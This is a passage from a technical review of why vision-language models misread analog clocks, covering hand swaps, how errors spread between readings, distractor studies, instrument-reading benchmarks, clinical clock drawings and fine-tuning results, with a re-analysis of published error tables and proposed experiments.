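| Llama-3.2-11B | 11.5% | 8.6% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 17.7% | 22.4% | 4.0% | 6.0% |
| ItsAboutTime | 29.0% | 25.0% | 7.2% | 18.5% |
| Llama-3.2-11B, trained on the photographs | 56.1% | 66.7% | 37.4% | 45.8% |

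All four got both right more often than they would have if the errors were unrelated, so their mistakes tended to fall on the same clocks. We would expect this if some photographs are harder than others. After a further round of training, Llama read 63% of drawn and illustrated clocks correctly but only 28% of wristwatches, which are often small, blurred or covered by reflections that can hide both hands at once.

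Differences in difficulty could account for the whole effect in the trained Llama. Suppose half the photographs were clear, and the model got the hour right on 85% of them and the minutes right on 95%, while on the other half it got 27% and 38% right. Its overall shares would then be 56% and 66.5%, close to the measured ones. Even if its errors on the two hands were unrelated within each half, it would get both right on 45.5% of the clocks, almost exactly the share Choi and colleagues measured. Hand swaps also add to the overlap in errors, because a single swap usually makes both the hour and the minutes wrong.

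Sometimes a single reading seems to contain two mistakes. *Time Wizard* includes a sharp photograph of a station clock at 1:20, which GPT-5.6 Sol read as 10:07. The model card calls this a hand swap, but swapping the hands gives 4:07. A swap would explain the seven minutes, which match the direction of the hour hand, but not the 10, which is directly opposite the 4, where the minute hand points. The model may have swapped the hands and also read the minute hand's tail instead of its tip. Claude Opus 5 read the same clock as 10:22, with the same wrong hour but nearly correct minutes. Something in the picture probably led both models to answer 10, whether or not they had swapped the hands.

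### The argument from a single hand

Fu and colleagues had better evidence that one error spreads to others than the fact that errors occur together. Their clocks had hour, minute and second hands, and they calculated each hand's average error on the 99 altered clocks that GPT-4.1 read without swapping hands.

| Hand | Ordinary clocks | Altered hands, not swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Hour | 2.4° | 7.3° |
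| Minute | 1.6° | 5.8° |
| Second | 1.4° | 4.8° |

All three errors at least tripled, even though the model had identified the hands correctly. The simplest explanation is that thin hands with arrowheads are harder to see or follow. To test this, Fu and colleagues drew 60 dials with only an ordinary hour hand, one for each minute mark, and another 60 with only an altered hour hand. They asked GPT-4.1 which mark, from 0 to 59, the hand pointed to. Its average error was 6.5° for the ordinary hand and 8.1° for the altered one.

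The new shape therefore cost 1.6° when the hand was alone, but 4.9° on a complete clock. The difference between these two costs is

$$(7.3 - 2.4) - (8.1 - 6.5) = 3.3 \text{ degrees}.$$

Fu and colleagues infer that the shape of the hand cannot explain the whole drop, and that confusion about one aspect of the clock also made GPT-4.1 worse at reading others. They suggest that the model may have been less certain which hand was which, even when it identified them correctly, and that this uncertainty made it worse at judging the hands' directions.

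This is a sensible design, because it compares the effect of the new shape with and without other hands. But GPT-4.1 read the altered hour hand slightly better on a complete clock (an error of 7.3°) than alone (8.1°). If the other hands had made the altered hand harder to read, it should have done worse. The 3.3° gap appears only because the model read the ordinary hour hand much better on complete clocks, with an error of 2.4° compared with 6.5° alone. It is hard to see why two extra hands would make an hour hand so much easier to read, unless the two tests measured different things.

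### The hour errors fit a count of whole hours

Fu and colleagues describe their unit only as the corresponding angle on the dial, and a wrong hour can be converted to an angle in two ways. The first measures the angle between the hour hand's exact positions at the true time and at the time the model gave, so reading 2:30 as 2:40 is an error of 5°. The second counts 30° per hour of difference between the hour numbers alone, so the same reading is an error of 0°.

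The published figures fit the second method. An hour hand takes 120 seconds to move one degree, so the exact positions would give an average error of 232.5/120 = 1.9° on ordinary clocks. The table has 2.4°, which is what we get if the hour numbers were wrong by a total of 12 hours over the 150 clocks:

$$\frac{12 \times 30}{150} = 2.4.$$

For the 99 altered clocks, a total error of 24 hours gives an average of 24 × 30/99 = 7.3°. The other hour figures in the table also fit whole-hour totals. The 84.0° error on the 45 clocks with swapped hands corresponds to exactly 126 hours. After Fu and colleagues trained the model further, its hour error on ordinary clocks was 0°, although its answers were still off by 34 seconds on average. Measuring exact positions would have given 0.3°, while counting whole hours gives zero if every hour number was right. The two remaining figures, also from after training,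 match totals of 15 and 100 hours. The chance that six unrelated figures would all fit this way is less than one in a thousand.

This is arithmetic on a published table, and anyone could check it against the individual answers, which Fu and colleagues have posted online. If it is right, the two tests they compared used different scales. Errors in the single-hand test were measured in steps of 6°, from one minute mark to the next, while the hour hand's errors on complete clocks were measured in steps of 30°.

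Counting whole hours can exaggerate an error. If a model reads 2:59 as 3:01, it is off by two minutes, but its hour number is wrong, so the error counts as a full hour, or 30°. This must have happened on some of the ordinary clocks, because the hour numbers were off by 12 hours in total, while all 150 readings were off by only 9.7 hours. It was much less common on the altered clocks, where the hour numbers were off by 24 hours and the full readings by 24.3. GPT-4.1 therefore did give the wrong hour more often on the altered clocks.

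A model can get the hour wrong without badly misjudging the hand's direction. If it reads 7:45 as 8:45 because the hour hand is nearest the 8, that adds 30° to the count even if the model located the hand exactly. Some of the 24 wrong hours may therefore be errors in converting a direction to a time, which a question about minute marks would not reveal.

### A small loss of precision can double the wrong hours

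Whole-hour counts can also miss small errors in direction. A reader who uses the minutes to work out the hour gets it right as long as their estimate of the hour hand's direction is less than 15° off, so only the rare larger errors affect the count.

We can use this to estimate what the single-hand results predict for complete clocks. Suppose that GPT-4.1 uses the minutes in this way and that its errors in direction follow a bell curve. With an average error of 6.5°, about 7% of its estimates would be more than 15° off and give the wrong hour. With an average of 8.1°, about 14% would, so a modest loss of precision would double the number of wrong hours. If each wrong hour counts as a 30° error, the average hour error would rise from 2.0° to 4.2°.

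The first prediction is close to the 2.4° in the table. The second explains a little under half of the rise to 7.3°. The rest could be due to error spreading, chance, or a flaw in the assumptions. An average error of about 10° for the altered hand, instead of 8.1°, would explain the whole rise. Over 60 pictures, the ordinary hand's errors came to 65 minute marks and the altered hand's to 81. Reading one hand backwards in a single picture adds 30 marks, so the 16-mark difference between the hands is not very reliable.

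### What still supports Fu and colleagues

The problem of whole hours does not affect the minute and second hands, whose steps are only 6°. The minute hand's error rose from 1.6° to 5.8°, and the second hand's from 1.4° to 4.8°. In the test with a single hour hand, the altered shape raised the error by about a quarter. The same increase would have brought the minute hand's error to only 2.0° and the second hand's to under 1.8°. Something evidently raised the errors on complete clocks more than the test with one hand would suggest.

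But Fu and colleagues never tested the minute and second hands alone, and the new shape may have harmed them more than the hour hand. These hands are usually thinner already, so thinning them further could leave too little for the vision encoder to detect. The altered clocks also seem to have had no ordinary hands left, so the test could not show whether an error passes from a changed feature to an unchanged one.

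When GPT-4.1 swapped the hour and minute hands, the error may also have spread to the second hand. Its average error on the second hand was 24.9° on those 45 clocks, compared with 4.8° on the clocks without a swap. Swapping only the hour and minute hands should not have affected its reading of the second hand, so it may sometimes have mixed up all three. Mistaking another hand for the second hand on about 11 of the 45 clocks would account for the difference. After further training, the error on the second hand fell to 8.4° while the error on the hour hand was still 66.7°, so the model could confuse two hands and still read the third fairly well.

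The trials in *How AIs Fail at Reading Clocks and Why That's Important* also suggest that some errors are independent. Colouring the hands removed nearly all the swaps but not the nearest-numeral errors. If uncertainty about the hands had caused those wrong hours, colouring should have reduced them too. Fuego also removed the numerals from one-handed dials, leaving only the tick marks, to test whether the numerals had been drawing the readings towards them. The readings did not improve.

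Fu and colleagues' results show that when the clock hands were altered, GPT-4.1 made other errors besides swapping them. The results are weak evidence that misreading one hand caused the model to misread another. They also come from only one model, and nobody has repeated the test with a single hand on a newer model.

### An elephant in the living room

Evidence of spread is clearer in pictures of whole scenes, where researchers can add one object and leave the others untouched. In *The Elephant in the Room*, Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018) tested object detectors this way. These are models that draw a box around each object in a picture and label it. They cut an elephant out of one photograph, pasted it into a photograph of a living room and moved it around. The detector often missed the elephant and once called it a chair. When the elephant was in some positions, the detector also stopped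 detecting a cup or a book, or relabelled a chair as a couch, although the elephant was nowhere near them.

The researchers measured this effect on 29 pictures, moving the pasted object five pixels at a time. At each position, they matched the detector's boxes with its boxes for the original picture and calculated their average overlap, counting a missing or relabelled object as no overlap. The score fell below 0.5, meaning that the detector's output for the original objects had changed substantially, in 20.6% of positions. When they counted only positions where the pasted object covered none of the others, the figure was 4.5%. By the strictest standard, which counts even tiny shifts of a box, it was 22.4%.

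Errors did spread, but large changes to objects that the pasted one didn't cover were fairly rare. Pasting also leaves sharp edges, which may disrupt a detector more than a real elephant would.

Rosenfeld and colleagues think the main cause is interference between features. A detector labels an object using numbers computed from a whole area of the picture, including some of the object's surroundings. They demonstrated this with a partly hidden cat that a detector had labelled "zebra", changing other parts of the picture but never the cat's own pixels. The label stayed the same when they blanked everything outside the cat's box, but became "cat" when they also blanked the parts of the box that did not belong to the cat. Adding random noise outside the box then changed it to "dog".

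The hands of a clock meet at the centre, so an encoder's numbers for one hand are likely to include part of another. If so, altered hands could interfere with each other in a similar way. However, the zebra is a single example, and the detectors are from 2018.

In one informal trial, the team tested text reading instead of object naming. They gave Google's text-recognition service a picture of a sign with a keyboard pasted far from it. The service read the sign as "dog bi" when the keyboard was in one place and as "La Cop" when it was in another.

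### Irrelevant pictures distract newer models

Vision-language models from the past two years show a similar weakness. *Back to the Question* (Huynh, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models on 9,052 questions, each about one picture, and included as many as five irrelevant pictures alongside it. Average accuracy fell by 3.7 percentage points with one irrelevant picture and by 13.3 with five.

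The extra pictures also made the input longer, which could lower accuracy by itself. Huynh and colleagues tested this by replacing them with plain black pictures of the same size. Five black pictures lowered accuracy by only 3.2 points, so about three quarters of the loss came from what the irrelevant pictures showed.

The models might also have looked at the wrong picture, and some of them did have this problem. But Qwen2.5-VL-7B picked out the relevant picture 99.4% of the time in a test about object sizes, and its accuracy there still fell sharply. Across all the tests, telling Qwen which picture mattered recovered only 2.3 of the 13.1 points of accuracy it had lost. When Qwen had chosen the right picture and the researchers removed the others, its accuracy returned to normal.

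This resembles what Fu and colleagues suspected about clocks, where GPT-4.1 seemed to identify the correct hand and then misjudge its direction. Huynh and colleagues also traced part of the cause, which nobody has done for clocks. In layers 9 to 17 of Qwen's language part, they blocked the connections through which the irrelevant pictures influenced the processing of the question's words. This corrected 47% of the errors caused by the extra pictures and spoiled 5% of the right answers. Blocking the connections between pictures corrected only 10% of the errors and spoiled 57% of the right answers. The irrelevant pictures had apparently affected the model's representation of the question, which it then used to examine the relevant picture.

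Adding details to a single picture also lowers accuracy. In *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026) added true but irrelevant details to 506 pictures, most of them charts, diagrams and mathematical figures. People checked that the correct answers had not changed. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 81.6% to 78.1%, a net loss of 18 questions. The version of Qwen3-VL-8B that answers directly lost 1.2 points, and the version that reasons first lost 4.0. Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost 6.3 points, and five models that other developers had built by training it to reason lost between 8.1 and 12.8.

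GPT-5 mentioned the added detail in 53.4% of its wrong answers but only 9.1% of its correct ones. This suggests that the detail misled it, although a model might also mention more of a picture when it is already unsure of the answer.

None of these tests involved clock hands, and a loss of a few points is far smaller than a tripling of the error. The tests make it plausible that one error in reading a clock would spread to the rest, but they don't show how large the effect would be.

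### Early mistakes in written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives mistakes another way to spread. Each new piece of text depends on the picture and on everything the model has already written. If the model wrongly writes that the hour hand points to the 7, that mistake can affect how it reads the minute hand. A short answer carries some of this risk too, because the model usually writes the hour before the minutes.

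Researchers have often found that wrong answers start with a wrong observation. *Seeing Is Believing?* (2026) tested models on visual illusions and strange images, and traced most types of error to an early misperception instead of faulty logic. *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Models* (2026) measured how often models described things that were not in the picture, and found a correlation above 0.96 between the rates in their reasoning and in their final answers. A difficult picture could raise both rates, though, so the correlation does not show that the reasoning caused the false answers.

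*Seeing Through the Chain* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) grouped the models' answers by whether the preceding reasoning contained such a false description. When it did, most of the answers were false too, a higher rate than for a similar model that answers without reasoning. When the reasoning contained no false descriptions, the answers almost always contained none either. Again, the researchers did not choose which pictures the models would misdescribe, so part of the pattern may be due to hard pictures causing errors in both the reasoning and the answer.

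In *Understanding the Effects of Distractors on Reasoning Vision-Language Models*, Bae, Ok and colleagues (2025) added up to four objects beside the one that a model had to classify, such as a birdcage beside a vehicle. They then counted how many of the visual details in the model's reasoning described each object. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking was right over 97% of the time when less than 20% of the details described the added objects, but almost never when more than half did.

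To test whether the reasoning was responsible, Bae and colleagues stopped the final answer from drawing on the words about the added objects, and accuracy rose. When they instead blocked the words about the object in question, accuracy fell. The model's written reasoning therefore influenced its answer. Instructing the model to identify the main object first and reason only from that object's features raised accuracy slightly, by 0.5 to 1.2 points.

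In *MM-Snowball* (2026), the testers deliberately introduced an error partway through a conversation about a picture by asking a question that assumed the picture contained an object it did not. If the model accepted the assumption, the next question referred to the object as "it", and the one after that asked for a comparison or a cause. Models tended to keep their answers consistent with the conversation instead of going back to the picture. Because the false statement came from the testers, its origin cannot be explained by the picture being hard to read.

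Long reasoning may also weaken a model's use of the picture even without a planted mistake. *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-VL-7B became steadily less accurate at judging statements about a picture as its reasoning went on, falling to about the 50% expected from guessing. With special training, its accuracy stayed near 90%.

A model can make a mistake in its reasoning and still answer correctly. *Do You See Me* (2025) found misperceptions in 29.0% of the responses in which Claude Sonnet 3.5, an older model, reached the correct answer. When reading a clock, a model might misplace the second hand and still give the right hour and minute.

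GPT-4.1 does not write out long reasoning by default, so this mechanism probably had little effect on Fu and colleagues' results. It matters more for newer models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, which used about 3,400 pieces of text per clock in the *Time Wizard* test.

### An experiment that would decide

The existing evidence about clocks lacks one comparison. Somebody would need to alter only the hour hand and check whether a model then reads an ordinary minute hand less accurately. If $E_{\text{minute}}$ is the average error in the minute hand's direction, the spread from the hour hand to the minute hand is

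$$S = E_{\text{minute}}(\text{altered hour hand}) - E_{\text{minute}}(\text{ordinary hour hand}),$$

where the minute hand looks exactly the same in both sets of pictures.

A complete version would make each hand absent, ordinary or altered. This gives eight kinds of picture, excluding the empty dial. They would include the single hands Fu and colleagues tested, the single minute hands they did not test, and clocks with one altered and one ordinary hand. All eight should show the same set of times, so that each clock has an exact counterpart. The experimenter should leave out times when the hands overlap, because one hand could hide part of the other.

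The experimenter should ask about the direction of each hand in a separate conversation, so that the answer about one hand cannot influence the answer about the other. The hour hand could be red and the minute hand blue in every picture, so that the experimenter can ask about "the red hand" without relying on the model to know which hand shows the hours. Finally, the experimenter should ask for the time, to distinguish errors in converting the directions to a time from errors in reading the directions.

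Every direction should also be in the same unit, such as minute marks from 0 to 59, and errors should be measured the shorter way round the dial. Cazzaniga's check of generated clocks similarly gave the shorter hand's position in hours, to one decimal place, and the longer hand's in minutes.

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The error on an ordinary minute hand rises when only the hour hand changes | Spread of error |
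| The error on each hand rises only when its own shape changes | The new shape is harder to read |
| The error on each hand rises when there is a second hand, whatever its shape | Clutter on the dial |
| The directions are accurate but the stated hour is wrong | A mistake in converting directions to a time |

The experiment could be small. GPT-4.1's error on the minute hand was 4.2° higher on the altered clocks than on ordinary ones. If individual errors scatter by about 6°, 150 clocks of each kind would be enough to detect a rise half that size. The experiment should test several models, some that answer directly and some that reason first, because a mistake can spread through written reasoning even if the encoder represents the two hands separately. It should also test people on the same pictures, since they too may find a minute hand harder to read beside an unfamiliar hour hand.

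## Whether the model sees a clock at all

A model that misreads a soft watch may still recognise it as a watch. IPTC describes the distorted-clock research as a study of whether models "genuinely understand" how to read the time, which is a separate question from whether they recognise a clock. A model could recognise every clock and still be unable to read one, just as many young children can point to the clock in a room long before they can tell the time.

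"Seeing it as a clock" can mean three different abilities, and each needs its own test.

| Ability | Question that tests it | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the object when its appearance is distorted | What is this object? | Calling a bent clock a plate |
| Giving the parts their roles | Which hand shows the hours? | Taking the minute hand for the hour hand |
| Using the object to tell the time | What time does it show? | Answering 8:45 when the clock shows 7:45 |

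Frequent correct readings are evidence of all three abilities, but wrong readings are much harder to interpret. For example, a model that reads 2:35 as 7:13 has probably found both hands and judged their directions well, but mixed up which one shows the hour. It is treating the picture as a clock, though perhaps only because someone asked it for the time.

### Right unit, wrong value

MeasureBench, the benchmark introduced in *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?*, partly separates recognising an instrument from reading it. It has 2,442 images, each with a question. Of these, 1,272 are real images of 26 kinds of instrument, such as clocks, pressure gauges, rulers and electricity meters, and a program generated the rest. For each real image, one person recorded the reading, another checked it and a third settled any disagreement. The benchmark accepts a small range of values for these images,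 because nobody can read a pointer between two marks exactly. It scores the value and the unit separately, so an answer of "40 psi" for a gauge showing 64 psi has the right unit and the wrong value.

They tested 18 models. These are some of the results on the real images:

| Model | Correct unit | Correct value |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.2% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 95.7% | 23.0% |
| GPT-5 | 96.0% | 19.9% |
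| Claude Opus 4.1 | 94.5% | 14.9% |
| Grok 4 | 80.5% | 7.7% |

Thirteen of the 18 models gave the correct unit more than 90% of the time, but all 18 gave the correct value on less than a third of the images. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model, gave the correct unit 96.2% of the time and got both unit and value right on 30.2% of images. If the unit and value scores cover the same images, it gave the right unit with a wrong value on 66% of them.

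Gemini read 80.2% of digital instrument displays correctly, compared with 31.5% of dials.

A correct unit is only indirect evidence that a model has recognised the instrument. Many gauges have the unit printed on the dial, so a model can copy "psi" without knowing what a pressure gauge is. The question can also reveal the unit, as in questions about a pulse or a volume of water. The researchers attribute the high unit scores to reading text or recognising objects, but the scores don't show which. Covering the printed unit would help distinguish them. The unit scores also reveal little about clocks, because a time such as 12:30:25 doesn't need a unit.

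Some models named the instrument without being told what it was. When asked only for "the reading of the measuring instrument", Gemini 2.5 Pro began its explanation by describing a graduated cylinder of blue liquid. In another example, a model correctly identified an ammeter, which measures electric current, but misread it by one small mark. The researchers report that models generally identify the instrument and look for its pointer, but they do not score this separately.

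### Telling the model what it is looking at

If models misread instruments because they fail to recognise them, naming the instrument in the question should help. MeasureBench tested this with two versions of most questions, one that named the instrument and one that asked only for "the reading of the instrument".

| Model | Correct unit, instrument unnamed | Correct unit, instrument named | Fully correct, instrument unnamed | Fully correct, instrument named |
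|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-Mini | 88.0% | 90.0% | 15.2% | 17.7% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 84.5% | 90.2% | 9.8% | 9.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 90.1% | 90.7% | 13.5% | 14.9% |

Naming the instrument clearly helped InternVL3.5-8B give the correct unit, but it didn't help the model read more instruments correctly. The other two models improved slightly on both measures. When the researchers also asked for as precise an answer as possible, naming the instrument raised GPT-4.1-Mini's fully correct answers by only 0.3 points and lowered Qwen's by 0.6.

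This is better evidence than the unit scores alone, because it tests whether failing to recognise an instrument limited the models' performance. For these instruments, it mostly did not. But most of them looked normal, so the models probably recognised them already and had little to gain from being told the name. The name might help more with a soft watch.

These scores all come from models released by 2025. Newer models read at least some dials much better, as GPT-5.6 Sol Max does on ClockBench, but Gemini 3.1 Pro still misread most of the clean clock images that Hu and colleagues generated. Neither test measures naming, so we can't tell how the gap between naming and reading has changed.

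### Clocks drawn by patients

Doctors collect many irregular clock drawings when they screen patients for cognitive problems. In the Mini-Cog, a short screening test, the patient tries to remember three words and draws a clock showing a given time. Some patients put the numerals in the wrong places or draw too many hands.

*A Visual Information Extraction System Using Multimodal Large Language Models* tested two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.4-mini, on scans of such pages from a Texas health system. Each model first had to sort each page into one of five types: three kinds of form without a Mini-Cog clock drawing, the Mini-Cog drawing page, and "other". It then had to extract the information on the page, including where each hand pointed and what time the clock showed. The test set had 95 pages of each type.

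The researchers measured how well the models recognised each type with the F1 score, which combines two shares. Precision, $P$, is the share of pages given a label that really belong to that type. Recall, $R$, is the share of pages of that type that received the label. The score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

and 1 is perfect. The table shows the results for the drawing page, with and without an example page in the prompt.

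| Model | Recognising the page (F1) | Fields correct, page type given | Fields correct, model must recognise the page |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.995 | 68.0% | 67.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, with an example | 0.984 | 77.7% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.699 | 77.9% | 45.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, with an example | 0.902 | 80.5% | 68.7% |

In the last column, a page scored zero if the model misidentified its type. GPT-5.4-mini, the newer model, extracted more of the information when it had the right page type, but it often got the type wrong. This is why it reached only 68.7% at best, while GPT-4.1-mini reached 75.3%.

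Without an example page, GPT-4.1-mini recognised nearly every drawing page, more than GPT-5.4-mini did, but got fewer fields right. Adding the example greatly improved GPT-5.4-mini's recognition but raised its score on the fields by less than three points. For GPT-4.1-mini, it improved only the extraction. Recognising the page and extracting its contents therefore seem to depend on partly separate abilities.

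GPT-5.4-mini could apparently extract most of the information from pages it had failed to identify. Precision can't exceed 1, so its F1 score of 0.699 requires a recall of at least 0.54, or about 51 of the 95 pages. If it recognised exactly 51, its 45.6% score, which counts the other 44 pages as zero, means it got about 85% of the fields right on those 51. To reach 77.9% on all 95 pages when it was told the type, it must then have got about 70% right on the other 44.

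This estimate is limited because the two scores come from separate runs and some fields don't require reading the clock. GPT-5.4-mini still got 39.5% of the fields right when it was given only the text that an older program had recognised on the page.

Recognising the page is also different from naming a clock. Printed words can identify a Mini-Cog page, although the text alone gave an F1 score of only 0.527. A model could see the clock and still classify the page as "other". GPT-5.4-mini probably put most of the missed pages there, because it confused the remaining types much less often.

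### When the drawing itself is unclear

The researchers reviewed the 130 errors that GPT-5.4-mini made on the drawing pages when the prompt included an example. They attributed 81 of them (62.3%) to ambiguous drawings.

| Problem with the drawing | Errors |
|---|---|
| Hands of similar length | 40 |
| A hand pointing between numerals | 16 |
| Numerals in the wrong places | 15 |
| Extra hands | 10 |

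In many of these cases the model's answer makes sense as a clock reading, such as 4:00 for the drawing of 12:20 with hands of nearly equal length. The model has assigned one hand to the hour and the other to the minutes, but the drawing does not contain enough information to confirm which is which. Such an error is not evidence that the model failed to see a clock.

The 62.3% may overstate how often ambiguous drawings caused the errors. The researchers looked for ambiguity only after finding an error, and they do not report how many equally ambiguous drawings the model read the same way as the annotators. The annotators also agreed closely on a shared sample, so they could often settle on one reading. Most of the clocks were probably fairly normal, since the median total score on these pages was 5, the highest possible on the Mini-Cog.

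### Classifiers can lose the name

Image classifiers can misidentify the object itself, whereas most of the models in MeasureBench recognize the instrument but misread its value. Inception-v3 mislabeled familiar objects when only their pose changed, and another classifier called a rotated digital watch a "chain". These classifiers were only naming objects, so they could not make reading errors.

It would be a mistake to assume that a vision-language model loses the name in the same way when it misreads a bent clock. Nobody has published the simple test of showing it the distorted clocks and asking what they are. The test should come before any mention of time, and it should include compasses, plates and pressure gauges. Otherwise a model that called every round object a clock would get a perfect score. A fair measure is

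$$\text{share of clocks called clocks} - \text{share of other objects called clocks},$$

which is 1 for a model that makes no mistakes and 0 for one that gives the same answer to everything. Choi and colleagues already include photographs with clock-like objects in their test set, but they score only the time.

### Ordinary success can hide an unusual method

Researchers also disagree about how much any failure on unusual pictures reveals. In *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* (2022), Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues argue that predicting people's responses or brain activity well doesn't make an image classifier a good model of human sight. Many features occur together in ordinary photographs, so a network can make the right predictions while using different features from people. Bowers and colleagues want researchers to change one feature at a time and check whether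 people and networks respond the same way.

The clock results illustrate their argument well. GPT-4.1 told the hands apart on ordinary clocks and began to swap them only when Fu and colleagues altered the hands, which suggests that it had relied on thickness.

But Bowers and colleagues ask whether networks see as people do, and a model could identify clocks correctly by an unusual method. GPT-4.1 swapping the hands is evidence about how it tells them apart, but it doesn't show that the model failed to recognise the clock.

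*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the paper with replies from other researchers. In one reply, Golan, Taylor and colleagues argue that neural networks are a language for expressing many different hypotheses about vision, so the failure of one network does not refute the others. This is a good reason not to generalise from GPT-4.1, especially since models of the same age differ widely on ClockBench.

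In another reply, *Neither Hype nor Gloom Do DNNs Justice*, Wichmann, Kornblith and Geirhos point out that networks develop quickly and that newer ones often succeed where current ones fail. Clock reading has improved in this way so far, but the higher scores do not show whether newer models use a better method. To find out, researchers would have to repeat the controlled test on them, changing one feature at a time as Bowers and colleagues recommend.

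### A model may know more than its answers show

The psychologist Chaz Firestone makes a different objection in *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* (2020). He distinguishes competence, which is what a system knows or can do, from performance, which is what it does in a particular test. A person who can't read a sign in the dark still knows how to read. Firestone argues that machines can also fail for superficial reasons, and that a fair comparison gives people and machines the same constraints. For example, people may seem much better than a classifier at describing a strange image partly because they can answer freely, while the classifier has to choose from a fixed list.

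This argument is convincing only if somebody can identify the constraint and show that removing it helps. Otherwise, any failure could be explained away. Fuego did something close to this by lengthening pointers until they reached the labels and by colouring clock hands. Both changes removed most of the errors they targeted, so the models probably understood the task but had trouble extending a short line or telling the hands apart.

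A model that can read a clock only when its hands are coloured still cannot read most clocks on real walls. Trouble detecting the hands is part of the failure when the task is to tell the time from a photograph, regardless of what the model has learned about clocks. Firestone's distinction matters more for the claim that the model has not learned what a clock is.

### Explaining a rule and failing to apply it

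A language model's correct explanation of a concept may not show that it understands the concept. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues tested whether models could use concepts they had defined correctly. In one example, GPT-4o explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB poem, then filled a gap in such a poem with a word that did not rhyme. When asked, it correctly said that the words did not rhyme.

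Mancoridis and colleagues argue that exams work for people because people tend to misunderstand concepts in predictable ways, so someone who can answer a few well-chosen questions about a concept can usually apply it. A model may misunderstand a concept in ways that no person would, so a good definition from a model is weaker evidence that it understands the concept than the same definition from a person.

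*Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?* includes a case that looks similar, an electricity meter with five small dials in which neighbouring dials turn in opposite directions. When a pointer is between two numbers, the reader should take the lower one, or 9 if the numbers are 9 and 0. Three models described the procedure correctly and then misread almost every pointer.

GPT-4o had all the poem's words as text, so a visual error could not explain the missing rhyme. But the models reading the meter first had to find the pointers in a picture, so they could have applied the right rule to the wrong positions.

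Other results from MeasureBench support that explanation. Giving the models step-by-step instructions for each kind of instrument raised the share of fully correct answers by 1.6 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.1 for GPT-5, and did not change it for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Worked examples did not seem to help. Six models improved little when allowed to reason at length before answering, and sometimes did worse. If the models had lacked the procedure, instructions should have helped more.

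ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark* suggests that clocks may be hard to read because models must reason about the picture itself instead of about text. The models did well on its follow-up questions once they had read a clock correctly, which is consistent with this explanation.

Correct answers can also mislead. In the graduated cylinder example, Gemini 2.5 Pro miscounted the marks, but a later mistake cancelled the first and it gave the right volume. GPT-5-Mini could not determine whether an ammeter showed 18, 20 or 22 amperes, but its answer of 20 happened to be right. A single picture is therefore not enough to prove that a model can read an instrument, or that it cannot recognise one.

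A text version of the clock test would help settle whether models can work out the time from the positions of the hands. An experimenter could describe a clock in words, with the shorter hand at 77.5° and the longer one at 210°, ask a model for the time, and then show it a picture of the same clock. If the model answers 2:35 to the description and 7:13 to the picture, it can apply the rule for reading a clock but has trouble identifying the hands in the picture. If it also answers 7:13 to the description, improving its image recognition would not be enough to correct the error.

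## What further training repairs

Several teams have trained models on clocks and tested them before and after. If training on more examples fixes a failure, a lack of examples was probably part of the cause. But if the model still fails on distortions absent from the training, it has learned to read the kinds of clock it was trained on, not a general rule.

### Training on the distorted clocks themselves

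Fu and colleagues first tested GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, on ordinary clocks from a synthetic collection, and its answers were scattered far from the correct times. After they fine-tuned it on clocks from that collection, it read new clocks from the same collection fairly accurately. A lack of examples was evidently a large part of its problem.

They then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 300 clocks of each version (ordinary, bent and arrow-tipped) and repeated the test on 150 other clocks of each.

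| Version of the clock | Average error before | Average error after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 232 seconds | 34 seconds | 85.5% |
| Bent dial | 1,381 seconds | 784 seconds | 43.2% |
| Thinner hands with arrowheads | 3,727 seconds | 2,894 seconds | 22.4% |

After training on 300 clocks with arrow-tipped hands, GPT-4.1 still misread such clocks by 48 minutes on average. Because the training set included altered clocks, this result does not show whether the model can handle a new distortion.

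Fu and colleagues point out that training helped most, in relative terms, on the ordinary clocks that GPT-4.1 already read well. In absolute terms, the average error fell least on ordinary clocks (by 199 seconds), more on bent clocks (596) and most on clocks with altered hands (833). But the remaining errors support their concern, because the average error on clocks with altered hands was 16 times that on ordinary clocks before training and 86 times afterwards.

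Most of the remaining error came from hand swaps. On the 45 clocks where GPT-4.1 had originally swapped the hands, its average error fell only from 10,089 to 7,937 seconds. If each repaired clock ended up with the same average error as the unswapped ones, training repaired about 10 of the 45. On the unswapped clocks, the average error fell by 32.5%, from 882 to 596 seconds. Errors on the hour and second hands of these clocks fell, but the minute-hand error rose slightly, from 5.8° to 6.7°.

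After training on 300 examples, GPT-4.1 still used thickness to identify the hour hand. If the only problem had been that it had never encountered thin hands, those examples should have been enough to correct it. Either it needed many more examples, or its reliance on thickness was hard to change.

The journal version of the study comes closer to testing transfer. Further training improved the models on familiar clock styles, but Stanford HAI reports that they still had trouble with unusual ones.

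### Seven thousand photographs beat a million drawings

Choi and colleagues compared three kinds of training images. The first set contained plain computer drawings of clocks. The second contained realistic pictures that an image generator made from such drawings, using their edges as a guide. The third was the training part of TickTockVQA, 7,236 photographs of real clocks. They tested every model on the same 5,247 photographs, which came from different collections than the training photographs.

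| Training | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Llama-3.2-11B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0% | 1.4% |
| Plain drawings | 16.1% | 22.1% |
| Drawings made realistic | 14.8% | 23.0% |
| Photographs | 20.3% | 45.8% |
| Photographs, then Swap-DPO | 23.1% | 46.2% |

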